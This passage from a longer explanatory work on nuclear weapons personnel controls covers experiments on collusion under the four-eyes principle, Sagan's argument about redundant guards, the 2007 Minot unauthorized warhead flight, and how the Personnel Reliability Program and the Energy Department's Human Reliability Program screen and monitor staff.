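The invented numbers above assume that an honest person stays honest with a dishonest partner. Laboratory experiments give some reason for doubt.

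Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *Corrupt Collaboration*, had German students play a dice game in pairs, with 20 pairs in each version. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the result. Player B saw the reported number, then rolled in private and reported a result too. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, and otherwise both got nothing. Over twenty rounds, the pairs reported 16.3 matches on average, compared with the 3.3 or so expected from honest players.

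People who played both roles alone reported 11 matches, so lying was common without a partner, but pairs lied considerably more. Half of the B players claimed a match in every round, including all five whose partner reported a six every time and only five of the other fifteen. Weisel and Shalvi think B players took a partner's blatant lying as an invitation to lie.

How the two were paid made a large difference. When B earned a flat €1 whatever the result, matches fell to 8.3, still more than twice the number expected from honest reporting, although B no longer gained by lying. Taking away A's stake had nearly the same effect, which surprised Weisel and Shalvi, since B alone decides whether the numbers match. The main results held in a second experiment in Britain, and doubling the stakes there changed little. Adding £2 to every payoff, so that a pair without a match earned something, seemed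 to reduce the lying, though the evidence was borderline.

Bribery games more directly test the "four-eyes principle," the civilian name for requiring two people to make a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added it to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behavior increased. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied it to the people offering the bribe. It made no difference when they played once, but they offered fewer bribes when the game was repeated. In a seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten compares these experiments with one by Frank and colleagues and counts two of the three as finding more corruption under the four-eyes principle. The three experiments are small and their results are mixed, so they cannot settle whether pairing makes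 people more honest, but they give reason to doubt that it always does.

None of these settings closely resembles the theft or sabotage of a warhead. The players mostly risked a little guilt for a few euros of research money. Weisel and Shalvi's players could not be caught, and nobody had told one player to watch the other. In a weapons team, each member has a duty to stop the other and faces punishment for failing, and hardly anyone would rationalize the harm involved.

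The experiments resemble a more mundane case, in which a crew signs for a step it skipped. Both members want to finish the job, pass the inspection and go home, and both get into trouble if the record shows a gap. Their interests are aligned, as they were in the version of the dice game that produced the most lying, and each can tell himself that he is helping a colleague. The flat-pay result suggests bringing in somebody who gains nothing from a clean record, such as an inspector from another unit. Going by these numbers, some of these outsiders would still help cover up the skipped step.

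### Can more protection make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan responded to the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once. For example, each added guard is another possible accomplice for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which an organization that feels better protected becomes overconfident and takes bigger risks.

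Under the two-person rule, staffing every job twice gives twice as many people a way to reach a weapon. A technician who knows that a partner is checking may check less, and the partner may do the same. A commander who trusts the rule may approve work on a weapon that he would not let one person do alone.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn's reply describes. One guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If a force's effectiveness is the chance that at least one guard succeeds, two guards are 84 percent effective, three are about 83 percent effective, and six are completely ineffective.

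Bunn's main objection is that there were no public data on how strong these effects are, so the conclusion depends on a guess about their size. If each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, five guards reach about 92 percent, and the total then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the total climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think individual effort collapses after a handful of guards. This is weak evidence, because Sagan's complaint is that such people have not thought about the problem.

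One guard is 75 percent effective, and two who kept their full effectiveness would reach 94 percent. With shirking, two guards reach 84 percent in Sagan's version and 87 or 92 percent in Bunn's. A second guard therefore helps in both versions, and the dispute is about the third, fourth and fifth. Two guards would be worse than one only if pairing made people so careless that each lost more than a third of their effectiveness, since two people at 50 percent are exactly as good as one at 75. Some of the hospital simulations come close to that.

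Bunn also described ways a larger guard force can help. Guards at some power plants had told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. One traitor would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but would make little difference among twenty. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule to its own critical jobs, which a small one may not have enough people to do.

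He also added to Sagan's worries, noting that a facility that has to expand its guard force quickly may overwork people, shorten their training and do weaker background checks. Weaker checks could matter for weapons crews, since the two-person rule creates a large demand for cleared staff. In the example above, loosening the screening enough to double the number of potential saboteurs would raise the chance of a hostile random pair from one in a million to four in a million, though one person working alone would still be far more dangerous. The harm would be greater if looser screening also let in people who are easier for a saboteur to recruit.

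Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further, arguing that redundancy of the kind Sagan discussed has little relevance to nuclear security and that planners should assess the risks of terrorism directly. That may be true of a guard force, whose members fight together, but the objection is weaker against the two-person rule, which uses one person as a backup for another.

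In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of a generic security system based on Sagan's three hypotheses and added guards to it. The results supported two of the hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, but the strengths of the effects in it are again assumed, so Bunn's objection still applies.

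Bunn proposed getting the data from mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already had to stage. He wanted independent teams to design them, because guard forces were unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. The same approach would work for two-person teams. Swain and Guttmann thought the best way to assess dependence was to watch people do the tasks many times and count. A weapons unit could do that by planting errors in training warheads and recording how often the partner catches the ones the first technician missed.

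## The 2007 Minot flight

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota took six nuclear warheads out of storage inside cruise missiles that they believed to be disarmed. Air Force personnel failed to catch each other's mistakes, and the next morning a B-52 bomber flew the warheads about 1,400 miles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where a crew discovered them that evening. The Defense Department called it a "Bent Spear", which *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* (Baker, 2007) describes as a serious nuclear weapons incident with no threat of detonation.

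Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. Major General Douglas Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses for Air Combat Command, which then ran the bomber force. The Air Force released his *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* with the names and some passages blacked out. A task force under Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, looked for wider causes for the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. The task force's findings are in the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

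### How the wrong missiles got onto the schedule

In 2007 the Air Force was moving its advanced cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale before eliminating them under arms treaties. Crews at Minot replaced each warhead with an inert payload. Each B-52 flight carried two pylons, which are racks that attach under the wings, with six missiles on each. Air Combat Command had chosen to fly the missiles partly because flying would take 8 months, compared with 24 by ground.

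The plan for 30 August listed pylons G2203 and G2377. In mid-August, supervisors in Minot's munitions squadron replaced G2203 with G2358, whose parts were closer to expiring. Crews disarmed G2358 and left the warheads in G2203. According to the Defense Science Board, the movement plan showed the change, but the documents people used for daily work did not.

Raaberg traced how the two came to differ. The squadron printed an official schedule every week, but nobody followed it. Supervisors worked instead from slides prepared by a very junior airman. On 16 August they approved slides that listed G2203. Somebody in weapons maintenance then ordered the swap without documenting it. The schedulers corrected a detailed list of jobs but not the slides, so G2203 appeared again on the slides for the week of the flight. Supervisors hurried through a review of these slides on 23 August because the building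 was about to lose power. One of them wrote down the two pylon numbers and copied them onto a whiteboard in the handling section.

The squadron's outgoing production superintendent knew the plan well and would probably have noticed the error, but he had stopped attending the meetings while he trained a replacement. He had warned the squadron's leaders that the replacement was not up to the job, but they had done nothing.

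Raaberg contradicts himself about the wing's official schedule for that week. In one passage it listed G2203, with the wing commander's approval, and in another it listed the correct pylon. Either way, the team that went to the shelters on 29 August fetched the two pylons its supervisors had told it to fetch. After that, the error could be caught only if somebody checked what the missiles contained.

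### The missed checks

The team opened the first shelter at 8:20 a.m. and brought out G2377, which was correctly disarmed. At 8:49 it opened a second shelter, which held G2203 and four other sets of missiles. The checklist required the team to inspect every missile in a shelter before doing anything else, by shining a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in each missile and reading the label on the payload. G2203 left the shelter at 9:12. Raaberg concluded that the team could not have checked all five sets in those 23 minutes.

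The witnesses disagreed about who was supposed to check G2203. The sergeant in charge testified that he had assigned two others to do it while he helped inspect the rest. One of the two, who was new to the job, denied this, and Raaberg believed him. A tow driver saw nobody with a flashlight. According to the sergeant, another team member asked whether G2203 was "good to go" and was told it was. Both drivers were required to confirm the payload before towing, but neither did.

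The team also missed other signs. Two sheets of paper on G2377 identified it as a disarmed package for the flight, while G2203 had no such sheets. Raaberg called it "simply baffling" that nobody noticed the difference.

A supervisor in the maintenance shop also gave a direct warning. While the team was still at the shelters, she learned by telephone that it was moving G2203 and objected that the pylon had never been through her shop. The assistant chief of the handling section promised to get back to her, but did not find G2203 on the schedule he checked on a shared drive. He telephoned the sergeant at the shelter, who told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. He then found G2203 on another schedule and on the whiteboard, was satisfied, and never called the supervisor back.

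The assistant chief did try to check, but the same mistake had been copied into the sources that reassured him. He dismissed the two that could have corrected him, the supervisor and the first schedule. Raaberg had no doubt that the supervisor would have stopped the move if the assistant chief had called her.

The munitions control center authorized the move without looking up either pylon. Its tracking database listed G2203 as carrying warheads, and still did during the investigation. The controller testified that nobody had trained him to verify the pylons' status during a move, and his supervisor confirmed this.

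The next check, at the aircraft, either failed or existed only on paper. The Defense Science Board counted four groups that should have verified the payloads: the breakout crew that opened the shelter, the convoy crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the aircrew. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), an Air Force general listed five errors, including the control center's failure, but did not mention the crew chief. Raaberg wrote that the crew that attached the missiles had to confirm only that each one was in its safe setting, and did so. The board based its sequence on directives, checklists and discussions with commanders, and cautioned that individual teams might not have routinely worked that way. Perhaps nobody at Minot thought of the crew chief's check as a real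 step.

The bomber and its crew came from Barksdale. On the morning of 30 August the instructor radar navigator, who was responsible for checking all 12 missiles, looked at only one, on the disarmed right pylon. The navigator told Raaberg that crews were trained only to spot-check, although most witnesses thought even a spot check should cover both pylons. Barksdale had also sent the smallest crew allowed, which left no second weapons-qualified navigator to help with the inspection.

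### Thirty-five hours

The B-52 took off at 8:40 and landed at 11:23. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), five munitions airmen came to unload the bomber at about 8:30 that evening, expecting inert missiles. One of them shone a flashlight into a missile on the left pylon, saw a live warhead, and called a supervisor. The team reported it and guarded the area until security forces arrived, and the missiles were in storage by 11 p.m. On 31 August, Air Combat Command appointed Raaberg to investigate.

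The warheads had therefore been outside storage and unrecognized for a little over 35 hours: about 23 and a half at Minot, less than three in the air, and nine at Barksdale. Senator Carl Levin's figure of more than 36 hours, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), is about right if counted from when the team began work that morning. Nobody had noticed the warheads were missing, so if the Barksdale crew had also skipped its check, nothing else would have revealed them soon.

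The weapons stayed on guarded bases or in an Air Force plane throughout, and in that sense the Air Force was right to say repeatedly that they were always secure and in the hands of American airmen. But a flight line with nuclear weapons is supposed to have extra security forces, and Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the Senate committee that Minot had none that night. At Barksdale, the bomber sat for nine hours without a special guard. Ordinary air base security keeps outsiders away, but many people work on a flight line, and they did not need to be certified for nuclear duty to walk past a parked bomber.

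The physical danger seems to have been small. The crew never powered up the pylon or armed the warheads, and could not have launched the missiles, but it could have dropped them in an emergency without knowing they were nuclear. The Air Force told the committee that such a drop was very unlikely to scatter plutonium, because the warhead uses an explosive designed to resist detonation in a fire or crash. Levin pressed the point, and Darnell later put the chance of a release in an aircraft accident at "very small, albeit not zero". Theft or tampering was probably the more serious risk, since the safeguards against both had lapsed for more than a day.

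### How the checks had worn down

The Defense Science Board found that crews had been simplifying their work for years without anyone above the wing reviewing the risks. Crews were supposed to finish inspecting a shelter, which should have taken about 45 minutes, before anyone did anything else. To save time, they had begun hooking up the trailer during the inspection, so an inspector who was still reading labels could delay the driver.

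Minot had also become less careful about marking disarmed missiles. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007 they used only a sheet of letter-size paper, according to the board, or one sheet on each side, according to Raaberg. No written rule specified the marking. Because Minot marked only the disarmed missiles, an unmarked missile could be either armed or a disarmed one whose sign had fallen off.

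The Air Force had also stopped requiring signed custody records for bomber weapons. Each crew had once checked the serial numbers and signed a form when it took over a weapon. The Air Force kept this procedure for the warheads of its land-based missiles but dropped it for bomber weapons, on the grounds that these moved only within a base, for exercises. Crews therefore no longer had to look at a warhead to sign for it by number, so a crew could take over six missiles on a colleague's word.

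Crews disagreed about what the remaining checks required. Their checklists included the step "verify which payload is installed", and some did not think this meant physically looking at it. The Air Force also permitted Minot to store live and inert missiles in the same shelter, though they looked identical from outside.

The Air Force blamed carelessness. Reporters asked Major General Richard Newton several times what reason the airmen had given for ignoring their checklists, and he answered that they had lacked attention to detail, which described what happened but did not explain it. Several of those most involved had invoked their right to silence. The board explained more convincingly that handling nuclear weapons at a bomber base had come to feel like an exercise, in which crews took weapons out, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically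 estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. Each shortcut saved some time and had never caused harm.

Newton also called the event an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen, but the board thought the problems behind it had developed over more than a decade. The board's evidence is stronger, because it interviewed crews uninvolved in the flight and found the same confusion about procedures. Raaberg found that Barksdale's aircrews had lost much of their nuclear skill. The flight's instructor pilot, a distinguished graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, had never touched a real cruise missile.

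Inspectors had noticed little of this. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003, over an error in loading missiles. It had also done well on all four exercises in preparing for nuclear war. Raaberg thought the inspectors had been firm and fair, but he wrote that units trained an "A Team" to meet them and kept a "B Team" out of sight. An Air Force review told the committee that commanders could know the inspection date as much as 18 months ahead and pick their best people. Such inspections show how a unit performs when it has prepared, so they could easily miss the drift in everyday work at Minot.

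The only earlier check to find a relevant problem was unannounced. On 25 June 2007, the wing's own quality staff tested a two-person handling crew on entering a shelter and checking missiles, and the crew failed. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on the day the warheads left storage.

### What the personnel controls did

Neither investigation reported a breach of the two-person rule. Raaberg found violations of the safety rules for bombers and of the order governing the missile transfers. The released version of his report mentions a "two-person policy" only when describing how a team enters a shelter. The board's findings on procedures do not mention the rule.

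This makes sense at the shelters, because nobody seems to have been alone with a weapon. The team had enough people, and any of them could have read the label, but they did not do the checking that the second person is there for.

On the flight line, the tow drivers unhooked the trailers in front of the bomber, left, and did not return. Nobody knew that there were warheads in the missiles, so nobody set up a no-lone zone around them. Under the Air Force's current standard, an opportunity to tamper is enough to violate the two-person rule, so there may well have been violations over the next day and a half. Raaberg does not report whether anyone was alone with the missiles, and it would have been hard to find out afterwards.

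The no-lone zone and the extra guards on the flight line depended on somebody knowing that a nuclear weapon was there, so they had no effect when nobody knew. The failure in the shelter had a different cause. The team had entered under the procedures for nuclear storage, so the rules were in force. A single checklist covered every nuclear-capable cruise missile, so the team had to read the label regardless of what it believed. It skipped this step because it thought it already knew what the missile carried.

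The maintenance supervisor knew that G2203 had not been prepared, and the database recorded the warheads, but the people moving the missiles either did not look for this information or explained it away. The airman at Barksdale had the same expectation as everyone at Minot, but he found the warheads because he did the check anyway.

The shared belief is also why four checks protected so little: they were not independent.

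PRP certification does not appear to have been the problem. Commanders suspended more than 90 people at the two bases from PRP duties while Raaberg determined their roles, so those people had been certified, and he does not report that anyone took part without certification. All 77 drug and alcohol tests were negative. Newton said that the airmen had been trained and knew the checklists, though the controller's testimony is an exception. The instructor pilot lacked the "combat mission ready for nuclear operations" qualification that the order for the flights required, but that is a training requirement separate from the PRP.

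There had been warnings of the kind the PRP is meant to catch. One of the two sergeants at the shelter had received letters of reprimand for a security violation and for not following a checklist. He may be the man who failed the test in June, but the redactions make it impossible to tell. The PRP regulation at the time told certifying officials to consider negligence in a person's duties, so his record was grounds for a closer look. Raaberg does not say whether anyone took one. He reports that one member of the squadron had tried to remove more of its sergeants from their jobs, but senior enlisted leaders had blocked him.

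Even so, taking that sergeant off the team might not have changed the outcome. The drivers, the controller and the navigator all skipped their own checks, and nothing suggests that they were unreliable in the PRP's usual sense. Raaberg summarized the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". Certification may even contribute to such trust, because people have less reason to doubt colleagues they know the military has vetted.

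### Consequences

The Air Force relieved the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October 2007 it relieved the commander of Minot's bomb wing, the head of the wing's maintenance group, and the head of Barksdale's operations group. The two colonels at Minot had been in their posts only since June, and Raaberg found nothing remarkable in their leadership, good or bad.

By February 2008 the Air Force had removed seven leaders, and 13 people had faced action under military law. Raaberg told the committee that about 25 people had failed in a duty, so most of the 90 people commanders had suspended were not at fault. He recommended reinstating many of them. The wing lost its certification for nuclear operations and regained it in March 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008).

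In June 2008, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates asked for the resignations of Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. He cited the Minot flight and the mistaken 2006 shipment to Taiwan of fuze assemblies for intercontinental missiles. He also appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), called for putting the bombers and land-based missiles under one command. Air Force Global Strike Command began to take them over in August 2009.

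### Remedies

The investigations produced about 128 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out 41 of them by the spring of 2008. It banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure. The Defense Science Board recommended that the wing commander approve any movement of nuclear-capable cruise missiles out of the storage area, and that crews sign for them by serial number at each handover. Because these rules would apply to every nuclear-capable missile, with or without a warhead, they would not depend on what crews believed was inside.

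Raaberg proposed that the crews who attach missiles to a bomber check them before and after loading, and that two weapons-qualified people check every missile before an aircrew accepts it. The second person would help only if both actually looked. He also recommended letting fewer people change the schedule and having each squadron and wing commander formally accept custody of the warheads. The lieutenant who kept the accounts had told Raaberg that no one else was answerable for them.

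Both investigations called for more demanding inspections, and Raaberg suggested going back to unannounced ones. The Air Force was still considering this in early 2008. It had immediately responded to the flight by inspecting every nuclear unit, and Newton reported at the October briefing that all those inspected so far had received the highest possible rating. This was weak reassurance, because Minot had passed the same kind of inspection.

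Raaberg also asked for a Geiger counter or similar test on every missile leaving the storage area. Like the flashlight, the counter works only if someone uses it. But someone who has never seen the schedule can use it at the gate, and a reading that detects a warhead is harder to explain away than a missing sheet of paper.

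## How people are screened and certified

As far as the investigators reported, the people who moved the warheads at Minot all held PRP certification, so an official had judged each of them dependable. The following example shows what officials base that judgment on under the current rules. An imaginary Air Force staff sergeant repairs conventional munitions and has just received orders to join a squadron that maintains nuclear warheads.

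### The post

The Department of Defense requires units to designate every Personnel Reliability Program post as critical or controlled and to keep the number of posts to the minimum the mission needs. Certifying officials review the list of posts each year. Keeping the list short means that the limited number of officials and clinicians have fewer people to screen.

The sergeant will replace worn-out warhead components, which takes both access and technical knowledge, so her post is critical. The crane operator who lifts the same warhead holds a controlled post, and the squadron's clerks and cooks need no certification. A bomber pilot holds a critical post, but the pilot of a transport plane that carries warheads as cargo holds a controlled one. Inspectors who will have access must hold the same grade as the job they inspect, and a certifying official must hold the highest grade found in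 the unit.

The distinction is harder to justify for bomb disposal technicians. Those assigned to a designated nuclear response task force hold critical posts. Those who would make only the first emergency response need no certification because the Air Force does not consider them to have access, though they might be the first specialists to reach a damaged weapon. Presumably the Air Force does not want to certify every bomb disposal unit for such a rare event.

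### From orders to signature

The Department of the Air Force screens a sergeant for a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) position before she moves to her new base. Its central Administrative Qualification Cell checks active-duty people against PRP standards within 60 days of their assignment notice. If her records raise no concerns, the cell can approve her without asking her future commander. It can also reject junior officers and enlisted people up to her rank on its own authority. If she passes, her old base monitors her until she reports to the new one.

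A critical post requires a high-tier background investigation and eligibility for Top Secret information. A controlled post requires a moderate-tier investigation and eligibility for Secret. Either investigation must be less than five years old, unless the person has updated the security questionnaire within that time. Anyone out of government service for more than 24 months needs a new investigation. People in certain posts that handle launch orders and codes are also subject to random polygraph examinations about espionage and similar threats.

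A specially trained clinician, called the competent medical authority, reviews the candidate's medical, mental health and dental records. The clinician has sole authority to decide which facts count as medical factors, but only the certifying official can decide whether they make the candidate unsuitable. To protect the candidate's privacy, the clinician may describe a condition in general terms, as long as the official learns everything relevant. The military can use service members' records without their consent, but civilians and contractors must authorize disclosure. If the records are inadequate, the clinician examines the candidate, with a mental health consultation "when indicated".

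**Personnel file.** The certifying official reads her file in detail, along with any local information about her conduct. If the cell has already passed her, though, the new base has to screen only the records added since then. This avoids duplicate work, but the new base will probably miss anything the cell overlooked.

**Interview.** The certifying official must interview the sergeant personally and may not combine the interview with a briefing for newcomers. The official explains the standards and tells her that she must report anything that could affect her own reliability or a colleague's. The standards include emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States, and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. An entirely trustworthy person might still fail the last standard because of moral doubts about the weapons.

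The Air Force allows the first drug test up to 30 duty days before or after certification, so the sergeant could work on warheads for about six weeks before giving a sample. Her partner provides some protection during that time, but it is hard to see why the test could not always come first.

A candidate has to show only the potential to become technically proficient. The Defense Department's policy, as *The President and the Bomb* summarizes it, requires people in nuclear weapons posts to be "fully qualified", but they can be trained for their particular job after certification. This is one reason a supervisor must separately verify that each member of a two-person team can recognize a wrong act.

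The certifying official then signs a form, and the sergeant is certified. The reviewing official, a more senior commander, does not have to countersign the form but must review every permanent disqualification and decertification. A second person therefore routinely checks for mistaken rejections but not for mistaken certifications. This seems backwards for a program meant to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons, though the reviewing official does screen and certify the certifying official and may look at individual records when necessary.

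### Interim certification

A sergeant with a Secret clearance from her old job may wait months for a new Top Secret investigation to finish. If the squadron needs her sooner, her commander may grant interim certification. To qualify, she must have a favorable investigation from the last five years and have passed the rest of the screening, and the security agency must have accepted her questionnaire and opened the new investigation. Her commander and the base's security office must also read the questionnaire and accept the risk.

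The unit then marks the member's interim status on its entry lists and on her badge, and tells her supervisors and the people who control entry, so that nobody pairs her with another interim member. If the result of the investigation is unfavorable, the Air Force must withdraw her access immediately.

The Defense Department allows interim certification for both critical and controlled posts, but the Air Force allows it only for critical posts, which are the more dangerous jobs. The Air Force probably makes this distinction because an interim candidate for a critical post has already passed the investigation that a controlled post requires, while a candidate for a controlled post who lacked a current investigation might have no recent record to evaluate.

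### The suitability factors

When the certifying official reads the files and interviews the sergeant, nine factors guide the decision. The Defense Department lists warning signs under each factor and circumstances that may offset them:

| Factor | Warning signs | What may offset them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty, repeated rule-breaking, secrets that invite blackmail, criminal associates | Correcting a falsehood before anyone raises it; removing the source of pressure; misconduct in adolescence without repetition |
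| Emotional, mental and personality disorders | A diagnosis or treatment that may affect reliability; poor attitude or motivation | A professional's recent opinion that the condition is under control and unlikely to return; a temporary crisis, such as a bereavement, that has passed |
| Finances | Unpaid debts, fraud, unexplained wealth | Causes beyond the person's control; counseling; good-faith repayment; a legal source for the money |
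| Criminal conduct | One serious crime or several lesser ones, including credible allegations without a charge | An old or isolated offense; coercion; acquittal; clear rehabilitation |
| Drugs | Any misuse; a substance use disorder; failure to finish treatment | Old or isolated use; completed treatment with a good prognosis |
| Alcohol | Drunk driving, violence, drinking on duty, binge drinking | No pattern or recent problem; after a diagnosis, treatment and at least 12 months of abstinence |
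| Sexual harassment and assault | Unwelcome advances, a hostile workplace, assault | Conduct that is not recent, without repetition; no other sign of poor judgment |
| Security violations | Disclosing secrets; deliberate, repeated or negligent violations | Inadvertent or rare lapses; poor training |
| Misuse of computer systems | Unauthorized entry, tampering with data, bringing in or removing equipment or software | An unintentional act; a prompt effort to put it right |

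Most of the offsetting circumstances concern whether the problem is likely to recur. A debt from a divorce may be nearly settled, for example, while an equal debt from gambling may grow and leave the candidate open to a bribe. The likelihood of recurrence also matters for past drug use, and the department says that using marijuana before joining the military does not necessarily rule someone out.

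Some of the warning signs are broad. "Poor attitude or lack of motivation" is listed under mental disorders, although a person can be unmotivated without being ill. Officials can also consider a credible allegation that never led to a charge. The department prohibits them from treating sexual orientation as disqualifying.

### Automatic disqualification and "common sense judgment"

A few findings leave the certifying official no choice. The Defense Department requires disqualification of a candidate, or decertification of someone already certified, for any of the following:

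- an alcohol use disorder, if the person fails or refuses the prescribed treatment;
- selling, growing or trafficking illegal drugs, including cannabis;
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- a severe substance use disorder;
- revocation of the person's security clearance;
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability.

The Air Force adds a positive test, confirmed by an investigation, for illegal drugs or for legal drugs without a prescription. The Defense Department reviews the services' rules for consistency and presumably accepts this as an application of its own drug standards rather than an extra requirement.

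The flashback rule is the strictest because a single use of LSD in adolescence disqualifies a person permanently, regardless of later conduct. Presumably the concern is that a flashback could come without warning during a task. Whether that risk still matters decades later is a medical question, but under a fixed rule the clinician cannot decide it.

Loss of confidence is an unusual item on the list because it is a judgment. An official who weighs the nine factors and decides against the sergeant can record that he has lost confidence in her, which makes disqualification mandatory. The list therefore does little to limit how strict an official can be, though it does limit leniency.

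Everything else depends on the official's "overall common sense judgment" of each case. Fixed thresholds would be more consistent, but they would treat someone in debt from a divorce the same as someone in debt from gambling. They would also give people a reason to hide treatment or debt, and the program relies heavily on self-reporting. The Air Force says that refusing certification is not a punishment, and it prohibits commanders from using the PRP to remove people merely to avoid risk. A commander who could reject anyone with a blemish would soon run short of technicians, and those left would include the people best at hiding their problems.

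The drawback is that the commanders who decide who is fit also have squadrons to run. The Defense Department makes them "exclusively accountable" for these decisions, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they deal with empty posts every day and may never see the consequences of certifying the wrong person. Two commanders could also reach opposite conclusions about the same sergeant. The central cell reduces this inconsistency for junior people, but its staff make the first decision without having met them.

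### The Air Force's guards

The Department of the Air Force screens its security forces through the Arming and Use of Force program instead of the personnel reliability program (PRP). The January 2025 rules apply to all of these forces, including those at bases without nuclear weapons. Commanders decide whether a person is fit to carry a gun, using the PRP's suitability factors as a guide. No one may do nuclear security work or serve as a guard on a two-person team without authority to carry a gun.

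The paperwork is simpler than in the PRP. Every guard needs eligibility for Secret information, a completed course of technical training and a medical evaluation. When a guard changes bases, the old commander signs the assignment notice to confirm reliability and notes on it whether the guard has an "unfavorable information file", which records misconduct. If so, the two commanders must discuss the file, and the new one has 30 days from the notice to accept or refuse the transfer. The new commander must also offer the guard a private conversation about anything that might affect fitness before adding the guard to the list of people who may draw weapons. Guards who perform nuclear duties take a drug test every calendar year, as people in the PRP do.

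A guard whose background investigation is out of date may do nuclear work on an interim basis after submitting a new questionnaire, if the commander has reviewed it and sees no unreasonable risk. The Air Force is therefore more flexible with guards than with others in controlled posts.

Failing the screening has worse consequences for guards than for technicians. A technician who is turned down for nuclear duty can still repair conventional munitions, but a guard who meets one of the Defense Department's conditions for automatic disqualification permanently loses the authority to carry a weapon and has to leave the security forces specialty. The rule makes sense, since someone the Air Force doesn't trust with a rifle near a warhead probably shouldn't carry one elsewhere. But it also gives guards more reason to keep quiet about drinking or past drug use.

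### The Energy Department's program

Civilians and contractors at the Energy Department build, dismantle and transport the warheads. The department screens them under its Human Reliability Program, which it created in 2004 by merging two older programs. The program's rules, in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the largest category of weapons-usable material, people who know the weak points in shipment security, and some others who could do comparable damage. The program does not divide posts into critical and controlled. Candidates normally need a Q clearance, the department's counterpart to Top Secret.

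The Energy Department's screening differs most from the PRP's in its psychological evaluation. Every Energy Department candidate takes a psychological test and has a semi-structured interview, in which a psychologist covers set topics but can ask follow-up questions. The interview is repeated every year and the test at least every third year. In the PRP, a candidate whose records look normal may never speak to a mental health professional. The Energy Department also requires at least one random alcohol test and one random drug test every 12 months, while the PRP manual requires no alcohol test.

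The decision also depends less on one person. A supervisor, medical staff, managers and the security office each review the candidate before an official certifies them, and they repeat the process every year. These reviews are closer to separate checks than the PRP's are, since the psychologist and the security office look at different evidence. The process also costs more, and the military would need many more psychologists to copy it.

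If the Energy Department revokes a person's certification, they have 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. A judge from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, who is outside the person's own management, presides over the hearing. The person may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the department's witnesses. The judge recommends a decision to the Deputy Secretary of Energy, who makes the final one.

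The Department of the Air Force offers much less. A person can send a written request for reconsideration, with evidence, to a policy office at Air Force headquarters, but it must go through the same chain of command that made the decision. The Defense Department requires the services to provide due process, but its PRP manual does not provide for a hearing. The difference is partly because the military can give an airman other work, while a contractor's employee who can no longer enter the plant may lose a career.

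The Energy Department takes people off sensitive work before holding their hearings. This avoids most of the problem a commander might raise, that hearings would make it harder to remove someone dangerous. A slow appeal leaves a post unfilled, but the person in doubt is kept away from weapons in the meantime.

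## How certified people are watched, suspended and removed

The imaginary sergeant who maintains warheads is now certified, but her screening covered her life only up to that point. She may since have run into debt, started drinking or hurt her back, so her certifying official has to keep judging her reliability for as long as she holds the post. The Defense Department calls this continuing evaluation, and it covers her work and her behavior off duty. The official, her squadron commander, cannot see all of that in person, so he depends on other people to report it.

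### Who reports what

Much of the information has to come from the sergeant herself. The Department of the Air Force requires her to tell her supervisor, commander or the unit's PRP monitor, who administers the program, about anything that could affect her reliability or safety on nuclear duty. Before any treatment or consultation, she must tell the medical staff that she is in the PRP, so that they know to pass on anything relevant. She must also report treatment that may affect her reliability, whether she gets it on the base, in town or remotely. Her commander may treat a failure to do any of this as a reason to doubt her reliability.

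A sailor in the PRP who is arrested has to report only the date, the arresting authority and the alleged offense, and the report does not count as an admission of guilt (Department of the Navy, 2016). This gives the certifying official enough information to decide whether to keep the sailor on nuclear duty without requiring the sailor to incriminate himself.

The sergeant and others in the program must also report anything in one another's behavior or circumstances that may affect reliability. Her partner on a two-person team sees far more of her than her commander does, and is the person most likely to notice that she is exhausted or smells of alcohol. But the partner may also be a friend, and colleagues have sometimes kept quiet. The Navy has supervisors tell their subordinates which coworkers do nuclear work, so that they know whom the reporting duty covers.

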